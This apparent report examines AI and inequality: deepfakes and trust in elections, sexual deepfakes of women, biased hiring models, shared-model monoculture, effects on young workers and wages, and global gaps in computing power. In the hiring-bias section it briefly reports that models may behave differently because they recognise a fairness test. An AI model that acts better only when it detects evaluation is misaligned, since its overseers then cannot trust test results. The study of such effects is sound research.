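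Epistemic erosion takes years, so it is harder to test in an experiment that lasts minutes. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick made an early attempt in *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), showing about 2,000 people in Britain different versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The deceptive versions left people more uncertain about what they had seen, without clearly making more of them believe it, and people who were uncertain trusted news on social media less. So a fake can still do harm even if it convinces no one. A single session can't measure how long the distrust lasts or whether it adds up over hundreds of fakes.

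Learning to distrust anonymous clips on social media is healthy, but distrust does harm when it spreads to sources that deserve trust, or when people stop trying to tell what is true. After the 2024 elections, one observer quoted by NPR described a polluted information ecosystem "where people just started to give up".

Chatbots do not yet offer much help to voters who keep trying to tell real media from fake. The Brennan Center, an American legal institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. They consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, according to Ahmed, who worked on the study, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a clip is genuine may therefore get a confident wrong answer. That answer could lead the voter to believe a fake, or it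 could help someone shown in a real clip dismiss it as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

There is good evidence that false signs of approval influence people, although it predates AI agents. For *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor worked with a news site where readers voted on one another's comments. They gave randomly chosen comments a single artificial upvote as soon as they were posted. Those comments ended with ratings about 25% higher on average. Artificial downvotes had no such lasting effect, because other readers corrected them.

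That asymmetry is a reason for concern about synthetic consensus, since it suggests that people resist fake disapproval better than fake approval. But approving a comment is a far smaller step than changing one's mind about abortion because two hundred strangers seem to agree.

### The case for scepticism

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown, mainly because demand limits how much misinformation people consume. Most people see little of it, and a small, very active minority consumes most of it. Those people already have more than they can read. They seek it out because of political commitments or distrust of institutions, which a larger supply wouldn't change. Better fakes would matter little because crude ones already satisfied this audience. Messages tailored to individuals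 would still have to reach them.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan came to a similar view by examining cases. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), they reviewed *WIRED* magazine's collection of AI uses in elections around the world. Half of the 78 had no deceptive intent. In Venezuela, for instance, journalists used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. For each deceptive item, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making it without AI. The cost was usually modest, because an actor, an editing program or an old clip with a false caption would have served the same purpose.

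Warnings about AI's effect on the 2024 elections, such as those PolitiFact recalls from before the American vote, mostly did not come true. VICE reported that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found almost no evidence that AI had affected that year's European elections.

Two developments since then weaken the argument without overturning it. Campaigns with large budgets now buy an audience for AI content, so it no longer depends on people who go looking for it. Chatbots also answer questions from people with no special appetite for misinformation, and can expose them to it without a visit to a fringe website. The sceptics' estimate of the money and effort forgery takes is also out of date. A forger could always hire an actor, but many would-be forgers never did, and a task that takes minutes at a keyboard attracts people who would not have organised a film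 shoot.

Another reply is that election studies look for the wrong kind of effect, because they test whether a particular fake changed a particular vote. If AI makes everyone slightly less sure of everything, this affects all candidates alike and does not show up in the result. Concern is widespread. FiftyPlusOne cites a Marist survey from March 2026 in which 85% of Americans expected AI political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. In surveys that Bode and Groome describe, election officials were concerned mainly about the accuracy of AI content on elections and its effect on public trust, which they regard as their most valuable asset.

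But if election studies can't detect a harm, the claim that the harm exists can't be refuted without some other kind of evidence. Trust in the American news media was falling for decades before ChatGPT, so a further fall would not by itself show that AI was responsible. Researchers would need to follow the same people for years and compare those who see many fakes with those who see few. Warnings can also do harm, because the bribed mayor can lie more easily to a public that keeps hearing that nothing on a screen is reliable.

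The sceptics therefore have the stronger case on election results so far. Short experiments make a gradual loss of trust plausible, but nobody has yet measured it over time.

### Sexual deepfakes of women and girls

Sexual deepfakes harm the victim even if every viewer knows they are fake, because the images exist and other people look at them. A label or watermark identifying the images as AI-generated therefore does little to help her.

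The UN Panel writes that some 99% of deepfake videos target girls and women, including women journalists. The best-known finding behind such figures is narrower. In its *2023 State of Deepfakes*, the company Security Hero counted 95,820 deepfake videos online and reported that 98% of them were pornographic and that 99% of the people in the pornographic ones were women. Multiplying the two shares gives about 97% of all the videos, so the Panel's broader claim would be nearly right for that sample.

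However, the sample dates from 2023 and relied heavily on sites devoted to deepfakes. It covered videos, so it missed still images and much of what people share in private chats. The 99% figure doesn't apply to deepfakes of politicians speaking or to the campaign ads of 2026. It means only that nearly all the people in the deepfake pornography that Security Hero found in 2023 were women.

The UN Panel gives separate figures for children. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images manipulated into sexual deepfakes. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse material, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025. These figures can't be compared because the first is an estimate of victims and the second is a count of files that one organisation examined.

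Sexual deepfakes can also serve as a political weapon. In 2018, a fake pornographic video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub spread widely after she criticised supporters of men accused of raping and murdering a child. She later said that she ended up in hospital and became more cautious about what she posted. In 2024, the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, searched deepfake sites for members of the US Congress and found sexual material depicting 26 of them. Of these, 25 were women, although women held fewer than a third of the seats.

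Disinformation and inequality meet most directly here, because this false content harms women for taking part in public life in a way that men in the same jobs rarely experience. The UN Panel says that AI-assisted misogyny online has "deterring effects". If some women decline to stand for office or drop a story as a result, an election changes before the campaign begins, and a study of how fakes affect votes will miss that change. It is uncertain how many women do so, since the evidence is largely self-reports from victims and women in public life.

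Frontier AI policy can easily overlook this harm because many of the tools involved are small image programs or "nudify" apps, which are too narrow to count as frontier AI under the British definition of 2023. The distinction has become harder to make now that the leading general-purpose chatbots also generate images.

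## How biased models carry inequality into decisions

The UK government said in 2023 that frontier models both contain and magnify biases, which are two separate claims. A model reproduces an inequality when it treats groups as unequally as its training data did, and amplifies it when it treats them more unequally. Researchers have shown many times that models reproduce inequalities. Models also amplify them, but only under certain conditions, and several recent language models show little racial or gender bias in hiring tests, or favour the groups people expected them to harm.

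### From past decisions to new data

In the earlier hiring example, the firm's model learned from its past hires, most of them men, and favours details more common among men, such as a career without breaks. The model scores 300 new applicants. A recruiter reads the 30 applications with the highest scores, interviews some applicants and hires a few. Those hires go into the records that will train the next version.

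Every step can pass on the old inequality. Training can also exaggerate a pattern in the records, a strict cut-off can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in whose applications get read, and the recruiter can come to prefer the kinds of candidates the model ranks highly.

A general-purpose language model learns patterns from a large body of text rather than from the employer's own records. Its developer may then add to or correct those patterns in post-training.

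Past inequality can also enter a model through the choice of what it predicts. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than they were. They made up 17.7% of those it picked, and would have made up 46.5% without this error. The algorithm was not a language model, but any system that learns from spending, arrests or past promotions can make the same kind of error.

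### Measuring a disparity

The selection-rate ratio is one group's pass rate on a screen divided by the pass rate of the most successful group. If 30% of men and 24% of women pass, the ratio is 24/30, or 0.8. The four-fifths rule, from American federal guidelines of 1978, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, so this screen is exactly at the threshold. Investigators can use the rule to decide where to look, but it doesn't settle whether anyone broke the law.

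Researchers often report the gap in percentage points instead of the ratio, and the two measures can give different impressions. In a 2004 American experiment, fictitious applicants with White-sounding names received callbacks about 9.7% of the time and those with Black-sounding names about 6.5%. The gap is 3.2 points, and the ratio is 0.67. If an employer called back 56% of one group and 52.8% of the other, the gap would be the same, but the ratio would be 0.94, which is close to parity.

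Bias amplification is the disparity in a model's outputs minus the disparity in the data it learned from. Suppose the firm's managers used to pass 30% of men and 24% of women, a gap of 6 points. If the model passes 30% and 18%, the gap is 12 points and the amplification is 6 points. If it keeps the gap at 6 points, the amplification is zero, although women are no better off than before. A negative result means the model has narrowed the gap.

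The cut-off score also affects the ratio between groups' selection rates. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, but one group's average is lower by a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread). A cut-off that admits half of the higher-scoring group admits 42% of the other, a ratio of 0.84. With the same model, a cut-off that admits 5% of the higher-scoring group admits about 3.25% of the other, and the ratio falls to 0.65. A popular employer that reads only the top few applications can therefore fail the four-fifths rule with a model that passes it at less selective employers.

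### How training can enlarge a bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) shows that a model can amplify the bias in its training data. The researchers showed 50 people sets of twelve faces for half a second per set and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on these 5,000 answers labelled 65% of new sets as sad, a bias of 15 percentage points compared with the participants' 3.

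To find out why, Glickman and Sharot trained the network again on two artificial versions of the labels, both with a 3-point bias towards "sad". The network reproduced the bias without amplifying it when the labels were otherwise correct, but classified every set of faces as sad when the labels were otherwise random.

Arithmetic explains the second result. If the faces give no clue to the label and 53% of the labels are "sad", always answering "sad" is right 53% of the time. Answering "sad" at random in 53% of cases is right only about 50% of the time (0.53² + 0.47²). A system trained to make as few errors as possible will therefore always choose the more common label when it has no other information, even if that label is only slightly more common.

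This is a reason for concern about hiring, where two managers often disagree about the same application and past decisions are noisy. But the evidence comes from faces rather than résumés, and an employer who uses a ready-made language model has not trained it on such decisions. Current language models have to be tested directly to find out whether they are biased.

### What tests of language models find

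Most of these tests copy the 2004 experiment. Researchers give a model applications that differ only in the name, and compare how it treats names that Americans associate with different groups.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran 24,024 such pairs through each of 14 models, which had to answer yes or no to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap found among large American employers in a field experiment with about 83,000 applications. Of the 13 models released since, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while ten of twelve later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

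Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected and then moved closer to neutral, as OpenAI's models did between 2023 and 2026. That is plausible, but the trend starts from a single model.

Other researchers have found the opposite bias. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan in which models favoured White-associated names in 85% of cases. Those models ranked résumés by how closely the text resembled the job description rather than answering questions as a chatbot does, which may explain much of the difference. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a study of 22 models and 70 professions that found a preference for women almost throughout. It suggests that the direction of bias may depend on how researchers frame the task and on gendered wording in the job descriptions.

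The way a model is tested can also produce a bias or hide one. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference by race after they corrected for multiple comparisons. The advantage of being listed first was at least as large as any racial difference they measured. One of their side tests at first seemed to show a penalty of 0.32 rating points for Black names, but the two groups of names had been attached to different applications. With that fixed, the penalty shrank to 0.01.

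Models may also behave well because they recognise that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models what an obvious name-swapping request was for, 89% of the answers described a fairness or bias check. When the comparison was hidden among candidates of varying quality, only 2% did, and the models still showed no detectable racial preference in hiring.

The same experiment provides weaker evidence about lending and medical triage. The models approved 56% of the loan files and escalated 36% of the patients, with no reliable difference by race. But each field had only twelve basic profiles, and the ranking test was too coarse to rule out a penalty as large as the one in the earlier study that prompted the work. Finding no bias by name also doesn't rule out unequal effects in lending. A 2022 study of American credit markets, which Gao and colleagues cite, found that machine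 learning predicted defaults more accurately but also widened racial disparities, because the gains from better prediction were uneven.

Name-swapping can only show whether a model treats two people differently when their files are otherwise the same, and inequality often shows in the files themselves. A model that ignores names but rewards unpaid internships will pass the test and can still fail the four-fifths rule.

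Age bias gets less attention than race and gender bias, but the results for age are worse. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten downloadable models to choose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, and varied one applicant's name and graduation date. They tested each model before and after post-training. After post-training, all ten models favoured applicants under 35 over those above 45, by between 1.2 and 12.7 points. On average, post-training made the models 3.6 points less likely to choose the older applicant.

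Post-training can reduce one bias while another appears or grows. It almost removed a bias against Black applicants in Gemma 3, from 7.1 points to 0.2, and in Granite 4 it turned a 6.5-point penalty for Black applicants into a 1-point advantage. But Granite 4 had no age bias before post-training and a 10-point bias against older applicants afterwards, and Nemotron Nano 3's preference for women grew from 3.3 points to 9.8. Developers can evidently correct a bias, so one possible reason for the uneven results is that they check mainly for the most publicized biases.

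### Whether reviewers catch the bias

In one survey cited by Kyra Wilson in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. Human review protects applicants only if the reviewer notices when the AI's advice is unfair.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how biased AI recommendations affect hiring choices, using 528 participants in the United States. Participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates for a job. Two White candidates and two Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates were equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was plainly unsuitable. With no advice or even-handed advice, participants chose White and non-White candidates at about the same rate. When a simulated AI recommended only the White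 candidates for well-paid jobs, participants picked both White candidates and one of the others about 90% of the time.

The 90% figure is how often White candidates were the majority of those selected, since participants who avoided the unsuitable candidate had to take two from one group and one from the other. At that rate, each White candidate had about a 95% chance of selection and each non-White candidate about 55%, a ratio of 0.58. Without advice, candidates in both groups had about a 75% chance.

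These reviewers reproduced the AI's bias without amplifying it. When the bias was milder and modelled on real systems, the AI favoured White candidates for well-paid jobs in about 74% of its recommendations, and the reviewers did the same in 75% of their choices. When the bias was extreme, they were slightly less biased than the AI. Recommendations biased against White candidates influenced reviewers just as much, even those who rated the recommendations as poor. "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases," Wilson said.

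The participants were online volunteers with little time and nothing at stake, and the AI was scripted. A professional recruiter who has to answer for a bad hire may judge candidates more carefully, and Wilson and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree on whether people strengthen or soften an AI's bias. The participants also started out even-handed, which many employers are not. Since participants followed the AI's advice whichever group it favored, a fair model might improve a biased manager's decisions, but this experiment could not show that. The researchers still argue, in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, that rules requiring a human in the loop don't address the problem.

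People can also absorb a bias and keep it when they judge for themselves. Glickman and Sharot had a new group judge sets of faces, seeing after each judgment the answer of the network that was biased towards "sad". The share of sets that participants called sad rose from 50% to an average of 56% over the session, and reached 61% in the last block. They answered before seeing the network's answer for the same faces, so they weren't simply copying it. There was no such increase in a group that saw other people's answers instead of the network's.

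In another experiment, participants saw pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed White men. Participants picked a White man as the most likely financial manager 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. A control group that looked at abstract patterns did not show this increase.

The same process can also improve people's judgement. Among participants who worked with an accurate algorithm, the average error in their own estimates of the movement of dots fell from 15.0 points to 13.5.

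### Whether the loop closes

In the faces experiment, the bias was 3 points in the first group of people, 15 in the network and about 6 in the next group, so one turn of the loop roughly doubled the bias in people. Repeated doubling would soon make even a tiny bias dominant, but later turns might instead shrink it until it died out. Nobody knows which is more likely in a workplace, because Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the altered judgements, and how long the effect on people lasts is uncertain.

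Such a loop is hard to break in hiring because the firm never finds out how the people it rejected would have performed. If the model wrongly marks down women returning from a career break, few of them are hired, and the new records contain little evidence that the model was wrong. An employer could collect such evidence by interviewing a few randomly chosen low-scoring applicants.

### When many employers use the same model

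A biased manager does limited damage because an applicant whom one firm treats unfairly has a decent chance at the next. Discrimination by people varies a lot between firms. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions.

A rejected applicant's chance of being accepted elsewhere depends on firms deciding separately. If ten employers each independently reject an applicant with probability 0.7, the probability that all ten reject her is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. If all ten use one identical screen, they all accept her or all reject her, so the probability of ten rejections rises to 70% even though no employer has become stricter.

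Algorithmic monoculture is the reliance of many decision-makers on the same or similar systems, named by analogy with a field of identical plants that one disease can wipe out. Bommasani and colleagues call the resulting harm outcome homogenisation, meaning that the same people get the bad result everywhere. They measure it by dividing the observed rate of universal rejection by the rate that independent decisions would produce. A value of 1 would mean that sharing a system had made no difference. For the ten employers with one screen, the value is 70/2.8, or about 25.

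Monoculture is realistic because few organisations have the resources to build their own systems, as *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out. By 2021 about 700 companies were using hiring software from one vendor, HireVue. But companies can adapt a shared model in different ways. Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, while sharing an underlying model did so only when it was adapted in certain ways.

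Buying from different suppliers helps less than one might expect, because their models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly on one multiple-choice set, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which were built by three different companies. Overlapping training data is one likely cause. The United Nations Panel adds that training on consolidated data may favour dominant languages and perspectives.

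Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real résumés, in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers decided independently, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer picked one of 20 language models at random, about 20% got none.

Part of that 20% is legitimate, since some applicants suit none of the jobs. Bone and colleagues tried to separate agreement about merit from shared bias. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the competitor more often than not. If each model had chosen by coin toss, about 1% of applicants would have been excluded. The actual rate was 5.6% before the models' post-training and 17.3% after it. Most of the increase came from growing agreement about skills and experience, which is what employers want from a better model. But the models excluded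 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones with the same qualifications. Older applicants could therefore face the same age bias at many firms, when it might otherwise have been limited to one employer.

Economists disagree about how much harm monoculture does overall. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that it can hurt employers too. Each firm gains by switching to a more accurate algorithm, but once they all use it, they chase the same candidates and lose the benefit of separate judgements. They can end up worse off than before the algorithm existed.

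The effects on applicants are more mixed. Employers still have jobs to fill, so when their favourites go elsewhere they move down the list, and a person whom every firm turned down in the first round may get an offer in the second. When Kim and colleagues included these later offers in their simulation, people who found jobs got employers they liked better when all firms shared one model, because the top candidates received several offers and could choose. The shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely, which helps people who don't have time to write many applications. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when employers chose at random.

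None of this helps the people at the bottom of the shared list, whom every firm ranks last and will rank last again the next time they look for work. A bias audit of one employer's screen is unlikely to find them. Ten firms could each pass the four-fifths rule comfortably while all rejecting the same people. An auditor would have to compare decisions across firms to see that, as Bone and colleagues want regulators to do.

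## How AI shifts income and power between workers, firms and countries

An applicant loses income if every employer's AI model ranks her last. AI can also widen income gaps when it isn't used to evaluate people, such as when a bookkeeper loses her job because software now does the accounts. Effects of this second kind depend on who has access to AI, who uses it well and who keeps the money it makes.

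### From a model to a pay packet

The United Nations Panel describes a chain that runs from AI technology through access, adoption and diffusion to economic outcomes. Technology sets the limits of what is possible. Access means being able to use AI, for example through a cloud service. Adoption means building it into an organisation's daily routines, which takes skills, data and money. Diffusion is the uneven spread of AI across firms, sectors and countries, and it shapes economic outcomes, including productivity, jobs and wages.

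Inequality can enter at every stage of AI's development and use. The few companies that build the leading models decide which languages and tasks those models handle well. A quarter of the world's people are offline and cannot use them. Adoption favours firms that can pay for it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives, mostly about their own companies, and found that more than half of the firms had invested in AI, while many smaller ones were only beginning. Whole regions can fall behind as AI spreads, and the income it generates can be divided unequally between owners and workers.

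Firms with access to the same chatbot can differ widely in how much they use it and what they gain from it. In a Danish survey of 25,000 workers in occupations exposed to AI, about 40% of those whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had used one at work, compared with 93% of those whose employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained people to use them.

### Narrower gaps inside a firm, wider gaps overall

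AI often helps weaker workers most. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents who received an AI assistant and found that they resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The less experienced agents became faster and better, while the best gained a little speed and lost a little quality, so the gap between good and poor performers at that company narrowed.

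The same change can widen inequality across a whole industry if only some firms adopt AI. Suppose two firms each have one worker who produces 80 units a day and one who produces 120. Firm A adopts AI, and its workers reach 130 and 150. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how unequal the workers' output is.

| | Before | After firm A adopts AI |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A's workers | 80 and 120 | 130 and 150 |
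| Firm B's workers | 80 and 120 | 80 and 120 |
| Average variance within firms | 400 | 250 |
| Variance between the firms' averages | 0 | 400 |
| Total variance | 400 | 650 |

The weaker worker at firm A gained the most and nobody produces less than before, but total variance rose by more than half. A researcher who studied only firm A would conclude that AI reduces inequality.

If firm B later adopts AI with the same results, total variance falls to 100, well below where it started. How long AI widens gaps therefore depends on how fast slower adopters catch up. In the 1990s, a few large companies invested first in computing, and cheaper software then spread the gains through the economy, as Roytburg (2026) recalls in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*. AI's gains may not spread on the same timetable, because AI needs far more capital. Higher output also may not raise pay, because firm A's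 owners might keep all the extra income.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already hurting a particular group comes from American payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month and ranked occupations by how far a language model could take over or speed up their tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The UN Panel still quotes the July 2025 shortfall of 15%.

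Employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The drop was mainly in occupations where AI does tasks outright, and was much smaller where it assists a person. Experienced workers show no comparable drop, and total employment has held up. The losses are easy to miss in wage statistics because base pay barely changed and the statistics leave out people who never got the job. One possible reason for the difference between young and experienced workers is that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks and manuals, which is most of what a graduate brings to a first job, more easily than knowledge from years of practice.

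Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these findings descriptive, and their checks show that exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Without controls, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for interest rates, remote work and the share of graduates in each occupation shrinks the gap to 8 points, with a margin of error from a 19-point fall to a 3-point rise. The adjustment for graduates accounts for most of that change, but it is hard to interpret. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or because AI does the work they used to do.

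Danish records seem at first to contradict the American ones. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that two years after ChatGPT's launch, chatbots had an average effect close to zero on earnings and hours in 11 exposed occupations, from accountants to teachers. The estimates ruled out effects larger than 2%. The study linked its survey of workers to official data on pay and hours, then compared people and workplaces that took up chatbots with similar ones that did not, before and after the chatbots arrived.

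The UN Panel may be right that the same technology has different results under different institutions, but the contrast it cites between Denmark and the United States is poor evidence for this, because the studies make different comparisons. When Humlum and Vestergaard compared occupations, as the American researchers did, they also found a decline in employment among young Danes in exposed jobs. They then split the trend by employer and found that workplaces encouraging chatbots had not cut young workers any more than other workplaces had.

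This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI, but it has gaps. The data end in December 2024, and the American shortfall has grown since then. The comparison group was also exposed to AI, since 40% of workers had used chatbots even where their employer did nothing to promote them. Comparing adopters with non-adopters would also miss the effect if employers everywhere hired fewer juniors because they expected AI to improve.

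South Korea's central bank reported in August 2026 that people aged 15 to 29 held 285,000 fewer jobs than four years earlier. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 94% of the loss, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Accelerates Youth Unemployment* (2026). People in their fifties gained 230,000 jobs over the same period, most of them in those same industries. Youth employment fell by 31.4% in information services and by 16.6% in computer programming. Unlike in the United States, more young Koreans also left or lost jobs they already had.

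These totals can't isolate the effect of AI, because several other things changed in the same four years. Hong (2026) reports in *AI 시대, 먼저 사라진 청년 일자리…4년간 26만개 감소* that Oh Sam-il, who heads the bank's employment research team, said it was hard to call AI the main cause. The bank also pointed to companies correcting for heavy hiring during the pandemic, a growing preference for experienced recruits, and remote work, which gives juniors fewer chances to learn from colleagues. The number of young Koreans is also falling, but that alone would not concentrate the losses in exposed industries unless those industries already employed most young people.

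In the Korean report, unemployment among young university graduates is now 1.6 points higher than among less educated young people, but the graduates' rate is lower than it was before ChatGPT. It fell from 8.2% to 7.0%, according to the earlier figures given by IANS (2026), an Indian news agency. These figures contradict The Asia Business Daily, which writes that the rate "increased to 7.0%". The gap opened because the rate for less educated young people fell faster, from 8.0% to 5.4%.

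The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, says its evidence does not show that AI caused the decline in young people's prospects, which began before large language models spread. AI probably still explains some of the American gap, though how much is unknown. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it is largest where people use AI to automate tasks.

### Wages, profits and wealth

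The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. Most of the rest goes to owners of capital, such as shareholders. In the second quarter of 2026, the US labour share fell to 52.8%, the lowest since records began in 1947. Economists disagree about how much AI contributed. Gregory Daco of the consultancy EY-Parthenon told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the decline largely predated the AI boom and came from older automation and cost-cutting. S&P Global (2026) calls technological change, especially AI, a leading contributor since the pandemic. The national figure doesn't show how much of the decline is due to AI, but the decline began decades before ChatGPT, so AI can at most have sped it up.

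Makridis and Johnston tried to measure AI's contribution directly, with data on over 95% of American employers from 2017 to 2024. They compared industries in the same state whose exposure to AI differed because they had different mixes of occupations before the pandemic. By 2024, an industry one standard deviation more exposed had about 10% more output, 3.9% more employment and a 4.8% larger wage bill. Suppose such an industry used to produce $100 and paid $60 of it to workers. It now produces $110 and pays them about $62.90. Workers get about 29 cents of each extra dollar, so they earn more in total, but their share of output falls from 60% to about 57%.

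Makridis and Johnston say the labour share fell by five percentage points, but their figures imply a fall of about three points, from 60% to 57%, or roughly 5%. A bigger problem is that the effects begin in 2021, when few companies used generative AI. Makridis and Johnston attribute the 2021 effects to early tools such as GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, but the pandemic boom in digital business is at least as likely an explanation.

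European research found a similar pattern in an earlier period. Regions with more AI innovation had weaker growth in pay and employment, especially for medium- and high-skill workers, according to Kaye's *AI innovation linked to a shrinking share of income for European workers*. Low-skilled workers' share of income fell less, mostly because slightly more of them had jobs, even though their wages stagnated or dropped, according to Naked Capitalism's *AI and the Distribution of Income Between Capital and Labour* (2026). The data cover 2000 to 2017, according to the financial newsletter longyield, so they describe an older generation of AI than chatbots.

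A study of Chinese listed companies, *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Income Share*, found the opposite. A 10-point rise in a firm's AI intensity, measured from the text of its annual reports, was associated with a 2.3-point rise in labour's share of the firm's income. Both results can be true. Labour's share of a region's income can fall even while it rises inside each firm, if AI helps companies that spend a smaller share of their income on wages to grow at the expense of others.

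Any shift from wages to profits matters for inequality because far fewer people live on profits. The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest tenth of American households own well over four-fifths of the shares that households hold. A worker whose pay stagnates while AI stocks rise falls behind shareholders in wealth even if she keeps her job. In South Korea, the main divide is between people who own homes and people who don't. The Herald Business' *AI seen widening income divide further* reports a central bank finding that young people and those who don't own a home have lost ground because widening income gaps, partly due to AI, add to an old wealth divide. Direct evidence about AI's effect on household wealth is still thin, and most of the argument is inferred from who owns shares and homes.

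Forecasts of AI's economic effects differ widely. In one full-automation scenario that the UN Panel cites, output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply, and the labour share drops from about 60% towards zero once AI does more than roughly 80% of tasks. At the other extreme, AI adds less than 1% to productivity in ten years, which would leave little extra income to divide.

### Countries that buy AI and countries that build it

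The gap between countries is widest in computing power. In 2025, the United States hosted 75% of the capacity of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China 15% and all other countries 10%. These shares are based on where the machines are located, not who owns or rents them, and they exclude clusters that operators keep secret. Firms in other countries, such as a bank in Nairobi, can still rent American computing power over the internet. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13.

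Customers who rent AI can use it but don't control it. The supplier can raise its prices or change its model, and a government can order it to cut off a foreign customer. The UN Panel therefore treats the AI divide as a gap in the capacity to shape AI as well as in the chance to use it. Other parts of the supply chain are even more concentrated, with single companies holding 80% or more of the world market in the most advanced chipmaking machines (ASML), leading-edge chip production (TSMC) and the design of AI chips (NVIDIA). Even companies that don't develop AI pay for that market power when they buy AI services.

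AI also shifts income between countries. If a chatbot replaces a call centre in Manila, the Philippines loses the wages and the tax on them, while the profit goes to a company abroad. Rich countries that depend on taxing wages face a similar problem, but the AI companies' shareholders are more likely to pay tax there.

Many governments are poorly placed to respond. The Panel cites a United Nations count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. A health ministry that has to buy its diagnostic model abroad may also have no say in the standards for testing it.

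People in poorer countries also use AI less. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025, about 25% of working-age people in the global North used generative AI, compared with 14% in the global South. The International Monetary Fund found fewer jobs exposed to AI in emerging and developing economies, so fewer people there stand to lose their work to it soon or to become more productive by using it. This finding is uncertain because most research on AI and work covers rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, while two-thirds of the world's workers live elsewhere.

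### Languages the models handle badly

People speak more than 7,000 languages, but AI developers build and test their models for only a small fraction of them. Models make more mistakes in low-resource languages, which have little machine-readable text to learn from, and those mistakes are harder to catch.

Suppose a clinic uses a chatbot to translate a prescription into Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, and the model turns "every eight hours" into "eight times a day". Neither a doctor who reads only English nor a patient who reads only Tigrinya can detect the error. In French or Spanish, the model would be less likely to make the mistake, and someone at the clinic would be more likely to notice it.

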